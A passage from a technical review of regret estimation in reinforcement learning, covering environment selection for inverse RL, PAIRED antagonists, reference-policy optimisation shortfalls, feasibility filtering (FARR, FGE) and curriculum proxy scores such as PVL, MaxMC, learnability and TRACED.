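B(M, π_g) = ( E[ V\*_r(M) ] − V\*_r̄(M) ) + ( V\*_r̄(M) − V_r̄(M, π_g) ).

The first part comes from disagreement among the guesses, and no policy can avoid it. The second is added by training on g instead of the mean. In the side-by-side maze, all of the 0.266 comes from training on g. In the maze with the wall, disagreement contributes 0.192 and the choice of g contributes 0.103. The algorithm can therefore select an environment in which the guesses agree completely but g differs from all of them.

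The searcher can evaluate π_g under every guess rᵢ using one batch of rollouts, by scoring the visited states under each rᵢ. Because value is linear in the reward, scoring them once under the mean of the rᵢ gives the average value. But the searcher must train a separate reference policy for each guess, because the best behaviour may differ between guesses.

The paper adds two adjustments. First, it rescales each guess by its minimum and maximum, because a guess with large values would otherwise dominate the sum. Second, it uses the absolute value of the difference when the learner chooses its second environment. At that point the learner has demonstrations from only one environment, so r₁ and g are two estimates of the same reward function from the same data, but the absolute difference still lets it discard environments that carry no information. Taking the absolute value changes the result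 only when π_g earns more under r₁ than the policy trained on r₁, which would not happen with perfect training.

### Building the environment state by state

If the transition probabilities are known and the set allows a separate choice of transitions at each state, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces training with its Algorithm 4, a form of extended value iteration. The algorithm keeps one table of state values for each guess and another for the best guess. In each round it considers every state s and every permitted transition matrix for s, which lists the next-state probabilities after each action. It selects the matrix with the largest gap between two quantities:

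- the expected next-state value after the best action under each guess, averaged over the guesses;
- the expected next-state value after the best action under the best guess.

It then updates all the tables using that matrix and repeats until they converge. It returns the environment formed by the matrices from the last round.

This makes it possible to search very large sets. One of the paper's experiments used random environments with 50 states and 15 choices of transitions per state, or about 6 × 10⁵⁸ combinations (15⁵⁰). Training a policy in each is infeasible, but one round of Algorithm 4 considers only 50 × 15 matrices. Averaged over five randomly generated problems, rewards learned in the selected environments led to smaller losses in 500 test environments than rewards learned from the same number of demonstrations in random environments or in a single fixed one.

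Algorithm 4 is an approximation, for the same reason that regret was hard to compute state by state in the previous section. Suppose a door opens with probability y, and the reward behind it is 1 under guess r₁ and 0 under guess r₂. Instead of going to the door, the agent can take a side exit worth 0.5 under both guesses. Without discounting, the optimal value at the door averaged over the guesses and the optimal value there under the mean reward are both 0.5y. The gap is therefore zero for every y, and the algorithm may return an environment where the door always opens or one where it never does. At the start, however, the regret depends on y. If the door always opens, the optimal values are 1 under r₁ and 0.5 under r₂, an average of 0.75, while the optimal value under the mean reward is 0.5, so the Bayesian regret is 0.25. If the door never opens, the regret is zero.

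### Selected environments against random ones

The experiments with Algorithm 5 used tasks for which only simulators were available. In one, an agent collects targets in a maze with continuous positions. The others used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (two legs) and Swimmer (a jointed body in fluid). For each task, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* created 20 candidate environments and 10 held-out ones by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. The learner received 50 demonstrations in total, spread evenly over ten environments in the maze task and five in the others. The first environment was always the unmodified one. Algorithm 5 selected each of the rest from a random subset of the candidates, while the comparison method drew them at random.

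To score a learned reward function, the paper trained a new policy on it in each environment and measured that policy's return under the true reward. Returns are normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The results in the held-out environments are below, with standard errors over five runs for the maze and ten for each robot. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming the runs are independent.

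| Task | Selected by regret | Selected at random | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 16 | 13 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | −4 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | −5 | 17 |

Selection by regret did better in the maze and Swimmer and slightly worse in Hopper and HalfCheetah. With so few runs, a difference has to exceed roughly 2.1 to 2.7 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the largest here is 1.5. Averaged over the four tasks, the advantage is 6 points with a standard error of 6. The results are compatible with a substantial benefit in some tasks and also with no benefit at all. They also don't show that selection by regret does harm in Hopper or HalfCheetah.

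The advantage of selection is somewhat larger in the 20 candidate environments. Scores there were 68 against 52 in the maze and 80 against 45 in Swimmer, with both differences close to two standard errors, and almost equal in the other two tasks. Since the learner chose its demonstrations from these environments, these scores are a weaker test of generalisation.

A third method, which received all 50 demonstrations in the unmodified environment, helps separate the benefit of choosing environments well from the benefit of having several. It scored 34 ± 4 in the held-out Hopper environments, 22 points below random selection, a gap of almost four standard errors. Variety clearly helped in Hopper, but there is no sign that careful selection added anything. In the maze, the single-environment method scored 52, about the same as random selection.

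Swimmer is an odd case because programs that only copied the expert's actions scored 110 and 130 in the held-out environments, above the expert and far above every method that learned a reward. The changes to gravity and body shape evidently did not require different behaviour. In a fifth task, the four-legged Ant, all the reward-learning methods scored below a random policy, so this task offers little evidence about selection.

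These scores do not directly measure whether Algorithm 5 found the environment with the highest regret, because the paper has no independent calculation of regret for comparison. The algorithm's choices in the maze task give some indication. In all five runs it avoided a maze that closely resembled the original and two that were uninformative, including one in which the agent could not move. This agrees with the formula, under which an agent that cannot move has zero regret for every reward function.

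Two later papers provide further evidence that choosing environments can help, using different selection rules. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and Wu (2026) greedily pick environments that narrow down the reward function in complementary ways. They report substantially lower regret in held-out environments than uniform selection achieves with the same amount of feedback.

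Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the earlier method, which Villin and Dimitrakakis helped develop, had no theoretical guarantees. Their replacement first cycles through all the environments to get a rough reward estimate, then ranks them by an upper bound on regret. This bound is large where the best policy is sensitive to aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. They prove that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the highest regret in the set falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

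### One antagonist instead of many reference policies

Training a new policy for every environment takes a lot of computation. An earlier method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains one reference policy and uses it in every environment. Dennis and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to train robust policies. It has three learners. The protagonist is the policy under training, the antagonist is the reference policy, and the generator sets the free parameters of the environment.

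In each round, the generator proposes an environment, and two policies, the protagonist and the antagonist, each run several episodes in it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and antagonist learn to increase this estimate, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. In some experiments, each policy instead maximised its own return.

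Dennis and colleagues found that taking the antagonist's best episode made the signal less noisy, but doing so also biases the estimate upward. Suppose the two policies are equally good and random transitions give each policy a return of 0 or 1 per episode with equal probability. The best of four antagonist episodes averages 0.94 and the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimate averages 0.44 when the true difference is zero. The estimate is therefore not a lower bound on regret, unlike a difference between two averages.

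Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist could not increase the regret even by changing their strategies together. For a fixed protagonist, this condition means that the generator has found the protagonist's worst environment, the one with the highest regret, and the antagonist has found an optimal policy for it.

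If the generator and antagonist can only improve separately, the guarantee is much weaker. The protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, but both may do badly. Dennis and colleagues tried two variants without a dedicated antagonist, using the return of the best performer in a group of policies as the reference. Agents trained with either variant solved less complex mazes than PAIRED agents did. In the original experiments, PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in a hand-built labyrinth, compared with 10% for agents trained against a generator that minimised their return.

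A shared antagonist estimates regret poorly in environments that it hasn't mastered. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in environments that are hard but feasible, both policies fail at first, so the estimated regret is zero and neither the generator nor the antagonist has anything to learn from. In maze B, an antagonist that earns 0.4, like the tested policy, would give an estimate of 0 instead of 0.5. A search for the worst environment would then pass over the maze as if it were sealed off. A reference policy trained only in maze B has a better chance of reaching 0.9, but it needs a separate training run. Later work on generating training environments often dropped the antagonist. According to *PACE* (2026), one such method, Prioritized Level Replay, avoids the inefficiency of training an antagonist by scoring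 each environment from the trajectories of the policy under training.

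## Errors that come from the reference policy

If the reference policy's value is below V\*(M), the estimated regret is too low. This can make the search return the wrong environment, because the error tends to be larger in environments that are hard to learn, and these are often the ones where a tested policy does badly. An error that was the same in every environment would not change which one the search returns.

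### The optimisation shortfall

Let π_M be the reference policy for environment M. Its optimisation shortfall is the value that it fails to reach:

s(M) = V\*(M) − V(M, π_M).

Leaving rollout noise aside, the estimated regret R̂(M) is V(M, π_M) − V(M, π). Substituting V\*(M) − s(M) for the value of the reference policy gives

R̂(M) = R(M, π) − s(M).

Suppose the shortfall is at most e in every candidate environment. Then the environment with the highest estimate has a true regret within e of the maximum. To see why, call the selected environment S and the true worst environment W:

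R(S, π) ≥ R̂(S) ≥ R̂(W) = R(W, π) − s(W) ≥ R(W, π) − e.

The first inequality holds because a shortfall is never negative, the second because S has the highest estimate, and the last holds by assumption. The result depends only on the shortfall in W, so good training in W alone would be enough, but the searcher doesn't know which environment W is. The same argument shows that the highest regret in the set lies between R̂(S) and R̂(S) + e.

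A large e leaves room for serious mistakes, as this example with two environments shows.

| Environment | True regret | Shortfall | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The search returns Y, although the tested policy has more than twice as much regret in X. The loss is 0.3, within the guaranteed limit of 0.4. If the shortfall were 0.4 in both environments, the estimates would be 0.1 for X and −0.2 for Y, and the search would correctly return X. The ranking of two environments reverses only if their shortfalls differ by more than their regrets do.

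A negative estimate such as −0.2 is useful because it shows that the optimisation failed. The tested policy can itself run in Y, so V\*(Y) is at least as high as its value. If the reference policy earns 0.2 less than the tested policy, it must fall short of V\*(Y) by at least 0.2. A positive estimate doesn't show whether the optimisation failed. The estimate of 0.1 for X looks unremarkable, although training missed most of what a better policy could gain there.

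The searcher can rule out negative estimates by starting the reference policy's training from a copy of the tested policy and keeping the best version found. An estimate of zero then means either that the tested policy is optimal or that training failed to find a better one.

Algorithm 5 adds another source of error by also training the tested policy π_g afresh in each environment. Poor training of π_g raises the estimate, while poor training of the reference policies lowers it, and the two errors need not cancel. When the algorithm chooses its second environment, it also takes the absolute value of the estimate, which turns −0.2 into 0.2 and so counts a failed optimisation as regret.

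### Why hard environments have the largest shortfalls

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* uses chains of different lengths to illustrate the problem. Each chain has H states. A step right leads to the next state, and a step left ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the last state ends the episode with a reward of 0. The best policy always steps right, so the optimal value is 0 for any chain length.

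An untrained policy that chooses each direction with probability one half reaches the end of a 5-state chain in one episode out of 16, and the end of a 20-state chain in one out of 524,288. The paper analyses REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that uses sampled episodes to estimate how to adjust the policy. The variance of this estimate increases with the length of the chain. Noisier estimates require smaller learning steps, so with the same number of episodes for every chain, the policy for the longest one improves most slowly.

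The signal also weakens as the chain gets longer. Without discounting, the untrained policy's value rises by 0.5 per unit increase in the probability of stepping right in the 5-state chain, but by only 0.00007 in the 20-state chain. Reducing the standard error of the estimated slope to the size of the slope itself takes about 13 episodes in the short chain and about 1.5 billion in the long one.

Reference policies given the same amount of training therefore fall short by different amounts. In their robot experiments, Lanier and colleagues trained each reference policy for 6 or 7 million simulation steps, depending on the robot but not on the strength of the disturbing forces. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* points out that such training may produce a poor policy in a very difficult environment, especially if a policy would normally need practice in easier environments first. A reference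 policy trained only in M never gets this practice, but the tested policy may have had it and can then outperform the reference policy.

The reference policy's shortfalls bias the search towards environments that the learning algorithm masters quickly. If the developers trained the tested policy with the same algorithm, both policies may fail in the same environments. The estimates are then close to zero where the tested policy is weakest, as happens in PAIRED when the protagonist and antagonist both fail.

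### A trained adversary can fall short too

To search for the lowest value, one can train an adversary that chooses the transition function to reduce the tested policy's return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for drug schedules in a simulator of prostate cancer. Each month, a policy uses measurements of a blood marker to decide whether to treat the patient. Its return is the number of months before the disease progresses, up to 65.

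Treatment policies were trained with 2,000 updates of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, using 512 new simulated patients for each update. Each policy was then held fixed while an adversary was trained against it, also with PPO. The adversary chose the tumour's growth and competition parameters from 32 variants in a set share of months, and the simulator drew a variant at random in the other months.

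An ordinary learned policy averaged 50.35 months in the original simulator and 17.46 when the adversary chose every month. A policy trained to withstand such changes averaged 48.45 and 25.08, respectively. The two averages under an adversary are only upper estimates of the worst case, because each is too high by however much the trained adversary falls short of the best possible one. The higher average of 25.08 may mean that the policy is robust, or partly that its adversary learned less well, so the true gap between the two policies could be larger or smaller than the measured 7.6 months.

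A clinical rule that pauses treatment when the marker has halved and resumes it when the marker returns to its initial level averaged 19.04 months when the variants were always random, but 19.13 when the adversary chose them in 10% of months. An optimal adversary can't raise the average, because it could choose at random and reproduce the 19.04. The difference is small and may be only evaluation noise. Still, the same comparison is an easy test of any trained adversary, because the worst-case value can't rise when the adversary gets more choice.

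A weak reference policy makes the tested policy look better than it is, because the estimated regret is too low. A weak adversary has the same effect, because the estimated worst-case value is too high.

### Regret that no single policy can avoid

Regret can also make a policy look worse than it is, even when the reference policy is perfect. If several environments look alike to the tested policy, no policy can match the specialists in all of them. In the two-door problem, for example, a regret of 0.5 was unavoidable.

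*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead a search. Its example includes T-shaped mazes with the goal in the left or right arm, where the agent can't see which. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong arm −1. A policy that turns at random earns 0 on average, while a specialist for either version earns 1, so the random policy has a regret of 1 in both. Always turning left gives a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. No policy has a worst-case regret below 1.

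The set also contains ordinary mazes, in which the agent earns at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so regret in them can't exceed 0.9. A search for the highest regret therefore always returns a T-maze, even if the tested policy never reaches the goal in any ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training agents on the environments with the highest regret, which they calculated exactly. The agents trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly in ordinary mazes. In another experiment, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When it could see the answer, the reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When it couldn't, the rewards were 10 and −10. Random guessing then earns −9.7 on average, so the unavoidable regret is 19.7, whereas regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. Agents trained on the highest-regret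 environments learned to guess and failed even when they could see the answer.

Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, deals with the highest-regret environments first, then sets aside every environment that the policy can't distinguish from these and repeats the process with the rest. ReMiDi agents always pulled the correct lever when they could see the answer, and did as well as the other agents when they had to guess. A searcher with a fixed policy can similarly remove the T-mazes after the first search and search again.

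The unavoidable part of the regret shrinks if the agent can tell early which environment it is in. In another example by Beukman and colleagues, the agent gets a hint about which of two environments it is in, then bets $100 on the answer. The hint is right 99% of the time. Following it earns $98 on average, and a specialist earns $100, so the unavoidable regret is $2. Without the hint, it would be $100.

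To find out how much of a high regret is avoidable, the searcher can train one policy on all the environments concerned, giving it the same observations as the tested policy. If the new policy's worst-case regret is 0.3 and the tested policy's is 1, at least 0.7 is avoidable. If the new policy does no better, the regret may be unavoidable, or the training may have failed again.

### Excluding infeasible environments

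To exclude infeasible environments from a search for the lowest value, the searcher has to choose a threshold λ and keep only environments in which some policy can reach an expected return of at least λ. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest average return that an optimal agent would get under any conditions it might meet after deployment.

Their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), trains a policy against an adversary that chooses environments to minimise the policy's return. It changes the payoff so that infeasible choices hurt the adversary:

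- if V\*(M) ≥ λ, the policy receives V(M, π), as usual;
- if V\*(M) < λ, the policy receives a large constant C, whatever it does.

The adversary's payoff is the negative of the policy's. If C is larger than any achievable return, every feasible environment is better for the adversary than every infeasible one. The adversary therefore never picks an infeasible environment at equilibrium, and Lanier and colleagues prove that the solution also solves the game restricted to feasible environments. A fixed policy gets its lowest payoff in the feasible environment with the lowest value.

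In one example game, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets (an easy one on the left, a harder one in the middle, or a locked one on the right). The policy can't see the bowl. It decides whether to try to fetch it and is penalized if it fails. In the original game, the policy never tries in any equilibrium, because the bowl may be in the locked cabinet. With λ = 1 and C = 500, the adversary receives a penalty of 500 for choosing the locked cabinet, so it uses the middle cabinet instead, and the policy always tries to fetch the bowl.

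The same thing happened in Lava World, a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent searches for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. Each step gives a reward of −1, entering lava gives −15 and ends the episode, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. The adversary can put the goal in the lava, which is infeasible for λ = −10. Without the penalty C, it always put the goal there, and the agent learned to jump into the lava immediately, since −15 is better than −20 for a fruitless search. Training on uniformly random goals had the same result, because most of the cells are lava. Training against the highest regret used mostly reachable goals, but its worst-case return over reachable goals was still lower than FARR's.

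Lanier and colleagues also compared the methods on their simulated robots, with three values of λ. FARR reached high worst-case returns in the feasible environments in every setting, while training against the lowest return consistently failed. Random environments and regret were competitive only in some settings, such as Hopper with λ = 600, where both worked well.

### How weak training makes a feasible environment look infeasible

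FARR judges whether an environment is feasible by the return of a trained reference policy. Apart from rollout noise, this return can't exceed V\*(M), so a return of at least λ proves that the environment is feasible. But a return below λ doesn't prove that it is infeasible unless the return is known to be close to V\*(M).

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the reference policy reaches only 0.5 in maze B from the first section, although 0.9 is achievable. The search then discards the maze as infeasible, even though it has the highest regret of the three mazes in that section. Under a regret ranking, the same shortfall would reduce the maze's estimated regret from 0.5 to 0.1, but the maze would stay in the ranking.

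Averaging over training runs makes this error more likely. For each force setting, Lanier and colleagues compared λ with the average return of their seven reference policies. If one policy reached 700 and the other six reached 300, the average would be 357. With λ = 400, the setting would count as infeasible, although the first policy's return shows that it is feasible.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* builds a classifier around this asymmetry. Its environments are deterministic, and the task is to stay safe for the whole episode, for example by not crashing. One safe run proves that an environment is feasible, while an unsafe run may only reflect a weak policy. The method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), therefore keeps a list of all the environments in which any earlier version of the policy has stayed safe. It trains the classifier on a mixture of two sources:

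- environments from this list, labelled feasible, with weight α;
- recent runs of the current policy, labelled by their outcome, with weight 1 − α.

The paper uses α = 0.5 by default. If a listed environment is equally common in both sources and the current policy stays safe there with probability p, the classifier's ideal output is (1 + p)/2.

| Environment | Current policy's success rate | Ideal output |
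|---|---|---|
| Feasible, on the list | 20% | 0.6 |
| Feasible, on the list | 0% | 0.5 |
| Feasible, never solved | 0% | 0 |
| Infeasible | 0% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still accepts a listed environment even if the current policy has forgotten how to handle it. This protection depends on the mixture. If the environment is three times as common in the recent runs as in the list, the ideal output at p = 0 falls to 0.25, and the classifier rejects it. The paper proves that the ideal classifier never accepts an infeasible environment, but a trained neural network only approximates this ideal.

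The remaining weakness, also shown in the table, is that a feasible environment looks the same as an infeasible one until some policy solves it. FGE therefore trains more often in environments that the classifier rejects. In one task, a one-legged robot had to recover after starting over a small gap between two platforms. The classifier soon accepted the flat ground, and FGE eventually spent a third of its episodes on the gap and solved it. An evaluator who had stopped earlier would have called the gap infeasible. A competing method, which favours environments where several value estimates disagree, never solved the gap. Scores based on the current success rate have a similar weakness, since they are zero for unsolved environments.

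The paper reports that FGE covered over 50% more of the difficult environments than the best earlier method. An environment counts as difficult if training on uniformly random environments never solved it. The true feasible set is unknown, so the paper counts an environment as feasible if any method solved it in any run. This excludes environments that no method solved, so all the success rates may be overstated.

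In this setting, measuring regret in a solved environment doesn't require a reference policy. The reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so one safe run shows that the best achievable return is 0, and the tested policy's regret equals its failure rate. This argument fails if transitions are random, because the safe run may have been lucky.

### Checks on the reference policy

The evaluator can double the training budget for the environments with the highest estimates and for those where the reference policy earned little, then check whether the ranking changes. If the evaluator keeps the best version of each reference policy, extra training can't increase the shortfall. A plateau in the returns doesn't show that the shortfall is small. In Lava World, Lanier and colleagues stopped training after 150,000 steps, or earlier if the average return had improved by less than 0.5 over 20,000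 steps. That rule may be reasonable in a small grid, but in the 20-state chain it would probably end training before the policy had learned anything.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed may produce very different policies. V\*(M) is a maximum over policies, so it should be estimated from the best run rather than the average. That run's return should be measured on fresh episodes, because picking the highest of several noisy averages biases the estimate upward. If one run reaches 0.85 and another 0.5, the weaker run falls short of V\*(M) by at least 0.35. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that they found a good policy. If each run has a one in ten chance of finding it, seven runs all miss it with probability 48%, and it takes 22 runs to bring this below 10%.

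**Environments with a known optimum.** In some environments, the evaluator can calculate V\*(M) without training and so measure the shortfall directly. Beukman and colleagues did this for mazes, where the shortest path to the goal determines the best return. Their robot tasks had no such solution. Each robot environment multiplied the robot's actions by fixed factors, and they used the return of a policy trained without this disturbance as the optimum, reasoning that a policy that knows the factors can correct for them. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. It would overstate V\*(M) if a factor were so close to zero that no permitted action could compensate. The environments with a known optimum should be about as hard as the rest of the candidate set, because a small shortfall in easy mazes is weak evidence of a small shortfall in hard ones.

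**Upper bounds from relaxed problems.** A relaxed problem removes an obstacle or gives the policy extra information. Any policy for the original environment can earn at least as much in the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem's optimal value is an upper bound on V\*(M). In a maze, the evaluator can ignore the inner walls and calculate the return for walking straight to the goal. Subtracting the tested policy's value from this bound gives an upper bound on regret, and subtracting it from the reference policy's value gives a lower bound. Suppose the relaxed mazes gave the following bounds, shown with the averages from the basic procedure in the previous section.

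| Maze | Tested policy | Reference policy | Relaxed problem | Range for the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (goal walled off) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.85 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.08 to 0.14 |

Maze C can't be the worst, because its upper bound of 0.14 is below the lower bound for B, so it doesn't need a better reference policy. Maze A can't be ruled out yet, because the relaxation ignores the walls that make its goal unreachable. A relaxation that kept the walls but let the agent move without errors would show that the goal can't be reached.

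Relaxed problems can also prove that an environment is infeasible, which training cannot do. If the upper bound from the relaxed problem is below λ, no policy reaches λ. But constructing a useful relaxation requires some knowledge of how the environment works, such as a map of the maze. If a simulator returns only states and rewards, the evaluator may know only the largest possible reward per step. The resulting bound on value, such as 100 for rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, is usually too loose to rule out any environment.

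## Scores that avoid training a reference policy

Curriculum methods, which choose a policy's training environments to suit its current ability, have to score thousands of environments. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random environments, runs the policy in each, stores those with the highest scores, and trains the policy on samples from this store. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored environments and scores the results. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used PLR with a store of 1,000 environments to train a robot-navigation policy in 42 minutes on one graphics card. Training a reference policy for each stored environment would take nearly 17 hours even at one minute per policy, and new environments keep replacing old ones. Both methods therefore replace regret with a proxy score, a statistic of the policy's own rollouts that is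 quick to compute.

One could also use these scores to search for the environment where a finished policy performs worst. But researchers designed them for training, and mostly judge them by how well the trained policies perform. The most useful environment for training is not necessarily the one where the policy has the highest regret.

### Positive value loss, maximum Monte Carlo and learnability

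The two most common proxy scores rely on a value function, which algorithms such as PPO train alongside the policy. This is a neural network whose output V̂(s) estimates the return that the policy will collect from state s onwards. After each step, the temporal-difference error compares this prediction with what happened:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

The error is positive if the step went better than predicted. The advantage estimate Aₜ adds up the errors from step t onwards, Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ (between 0 and 1) controls how much later errors count. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the positive advantages over an episode of T steps:

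PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0).

The intuition is that a return above the prediction shows room for improvement, because the policy can do better here than it usually does. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) instead takes R_max, the highest return that the policy has ever achieved in the environment, as a stand-in for the best achievable value:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V̂(sₜ)).

The learnability of an environment is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of episodes in which the policy succeeds, so computing it requires no value function. Rutherford and colleagues, who adopted this score from earlier curriculum research, explain it as the chance of a successful episode to learn from (p) times the remaining room for improvement (1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and is zero if the policy always succeeds or always fails. Estimating it takes several episodes per environment, because a single episode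 gives an estimate of 0 or 1 for p, and therefore a score of zero.

This example compares the three scores with regret. Reaching the goal of a maze earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, λ is 1, and the outcome of an episode is uncertain until its last step. The value function doesn't distinguish between five mazes and predicts 0.6 at every step in all of them. Every advantage is then 0.4 in a successful episode and −0.6 in a failed one. The scores, averaged over many episodes, are as follows.

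| Maze | Success rate | Regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Half solved | 50% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Rarely solved | 10% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0% | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

PVL ranks the four solvable mazes in the reverse order of regret. MaxMC gives the same score to every maze that the policy has ever solved, and learnability is highest for the maze that the policy solves half the time.

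An exact value function would predict p at every step. In the first three mazes, MaxMC would then equal the regret, 1 − p, but PVL would equal learnability, p(1 − p), instead. The maze with the highest regret would still score zero on MaxMC, PVL and learnability.

MaxMC can also be biased upward when transitions are random, because R_max may come from a lucky episode. PAIRED's use of the antagonist's best episode causes the same bias. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds that MaxMC needs enough episodes for R_max to approach the best return, and that it suits only tasks that give their reward at the end. In other tasks, rewards already collected would count as a shortfall, because R_max covers the whole episode while V̂(sₜ) estimates only the reward still to come.

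### The test on 2,500 navigation environments

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot senses walls with a laser scanner and must reach a goal without colliding. They took the best policy that PLR had trained with MaxMC and ran it on random maps. They then selected 2,500 of the maps, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate between 0 and 1. They ran the policy again on each of these maps, for 512 steps in ten parallel copies, and averaged the scores.

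The robot either reaches the goal or fails, so its regret on a solvable map is roughly 1 − p. An ideal regret score would fall steadily as the success rate rises, giving a correlation close to −1. MaxMC instead rose slightly with the success rate and showed no correlation with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the policy had already mastered ranked alongside those it could still learn from. Rutherford and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the scores against average reward. They suspect the value function is the cause, because laser readings reveal too little of the map for accurate predictions. The five mazes above show how this can happen.

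Policies succeeded in 84% to 85% of episodes in the environments that PLR stored during training and 94% to 97% in those that ACCEL stored. Average learnability was at most 0.02 in both cases. In environments drawn at random, a policy succeeded in 69% of episodes, though some of those environments may have been unsolvable. Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), regularly runs the policy in thousands of random environments and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p). The policy succeeded in 59% of episodes in the environments SFL selected, and their average learnability was 0.22.

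Rutherford and colleagues also trained a policy on only solvable maps with 1 − p as the score, which is close to using true regret. This was the only method that matched SFL both on the hardest of a large sample of maps and on a hand-designed test set. The failure of PVL and MaxMC is therefore not evidence against regret as a training target. Without the restriction to solvable maps, the same score gave poor results because it gave high scores to maps that no policy could solve.

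Further experiments suggest that the score itself is the problem. PLR and ACCEL trained better policies when they used learnability instead of MaxMC. A score close to 1 − p, but set to zero for maps that the policy never solved, worked about as well as learnability in JaxNav. It did worse in XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with varying rules and goals.

The correlation test used one policy in one simulator, and learnability applies only to tasks with two outcomes and deterministic transitions. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return as the score. But when transitions are random, that variance also includes the effect of chance in the environment. An environment that gives a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the policy does, would get the highest possible score even though its regret is zero.

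### Adding a transition-prediction error

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a second term to PVL. They split the regret of a single action into three parts:

- the error in an estimate of the optimal value;
- the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the chosen one;
- the difference in the value expected afterwards.

They argue that PVL covers only the first part, and that the third depends partly on how well a learned model predicts the environment's transitions. They therefore train a neural network to predict what the policy will observe after each action. The new score is

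PVL + α × (average prediction error over the episode),

where α sets the weight of the new term.

The argument is loose in places. The first part concerns the optimal value, but PVL uses the value function of the current policy. Nothing in the score corresponds to the second part. For the third, Cho and colleagues show that the prediction error puts an upper limit on the contribution of a wrong model, so the contribution can be small even when the error is large. In a maze with randomly flickering lights, the prediction error would stay high even if the policy took the shortest route every time.

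They tested policies in 12 mazes that had not appeared in training. After 10,000 updates, policies trained with α = 1 solved 70% (standard error 4), compared with 60% (standard error 10) for α = 0, which leaves PVL as the only regret estimate. The difference is about one standard error. Policies trained with α = 100 solved 7%, so the score works badly when the prediction error dominates it.

The results were somewhat clearer for BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to cross stairs, pits and stumps, and the maximum return is 300. The standard errors below are over five runs.

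| Training method | Average return on six test terrains |
|---|---|
| ACCEL with PVL | 50 ± 11 |
| ACCEL with PVL and prediction error | 78 ± 18 |
| TRACED | 90 ± 13 |

TRACED also gives higher priority to environments where training was followed by better scores in other environments. The full method's advantage over ACCEL is 40 points, or 2.4 standard errors, but the prediction error alone accounts for 28 of those points, or 1.4 standard errors. In both tasks, TRACED scored at least as well overall after 10,000 updates as the competing methods did after 20,000, and each update took only 6% to 7% longer than ACCEL's.

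TRACED also stored harder terrain. After 10,000 updates, 14.6% of its stored terrains exceeded at least two of four difficulty thresholds, on measures such as stump height and pit width, while none of ACCEL's did. This is evidence that the score measures difficulty, but difficult terrain has low regret if no policy can cross it.

### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues object that PVL rewards episodes that go better than predicted, although episodes in a hard environment are more likely to go worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), is based on a lower bound on regret.

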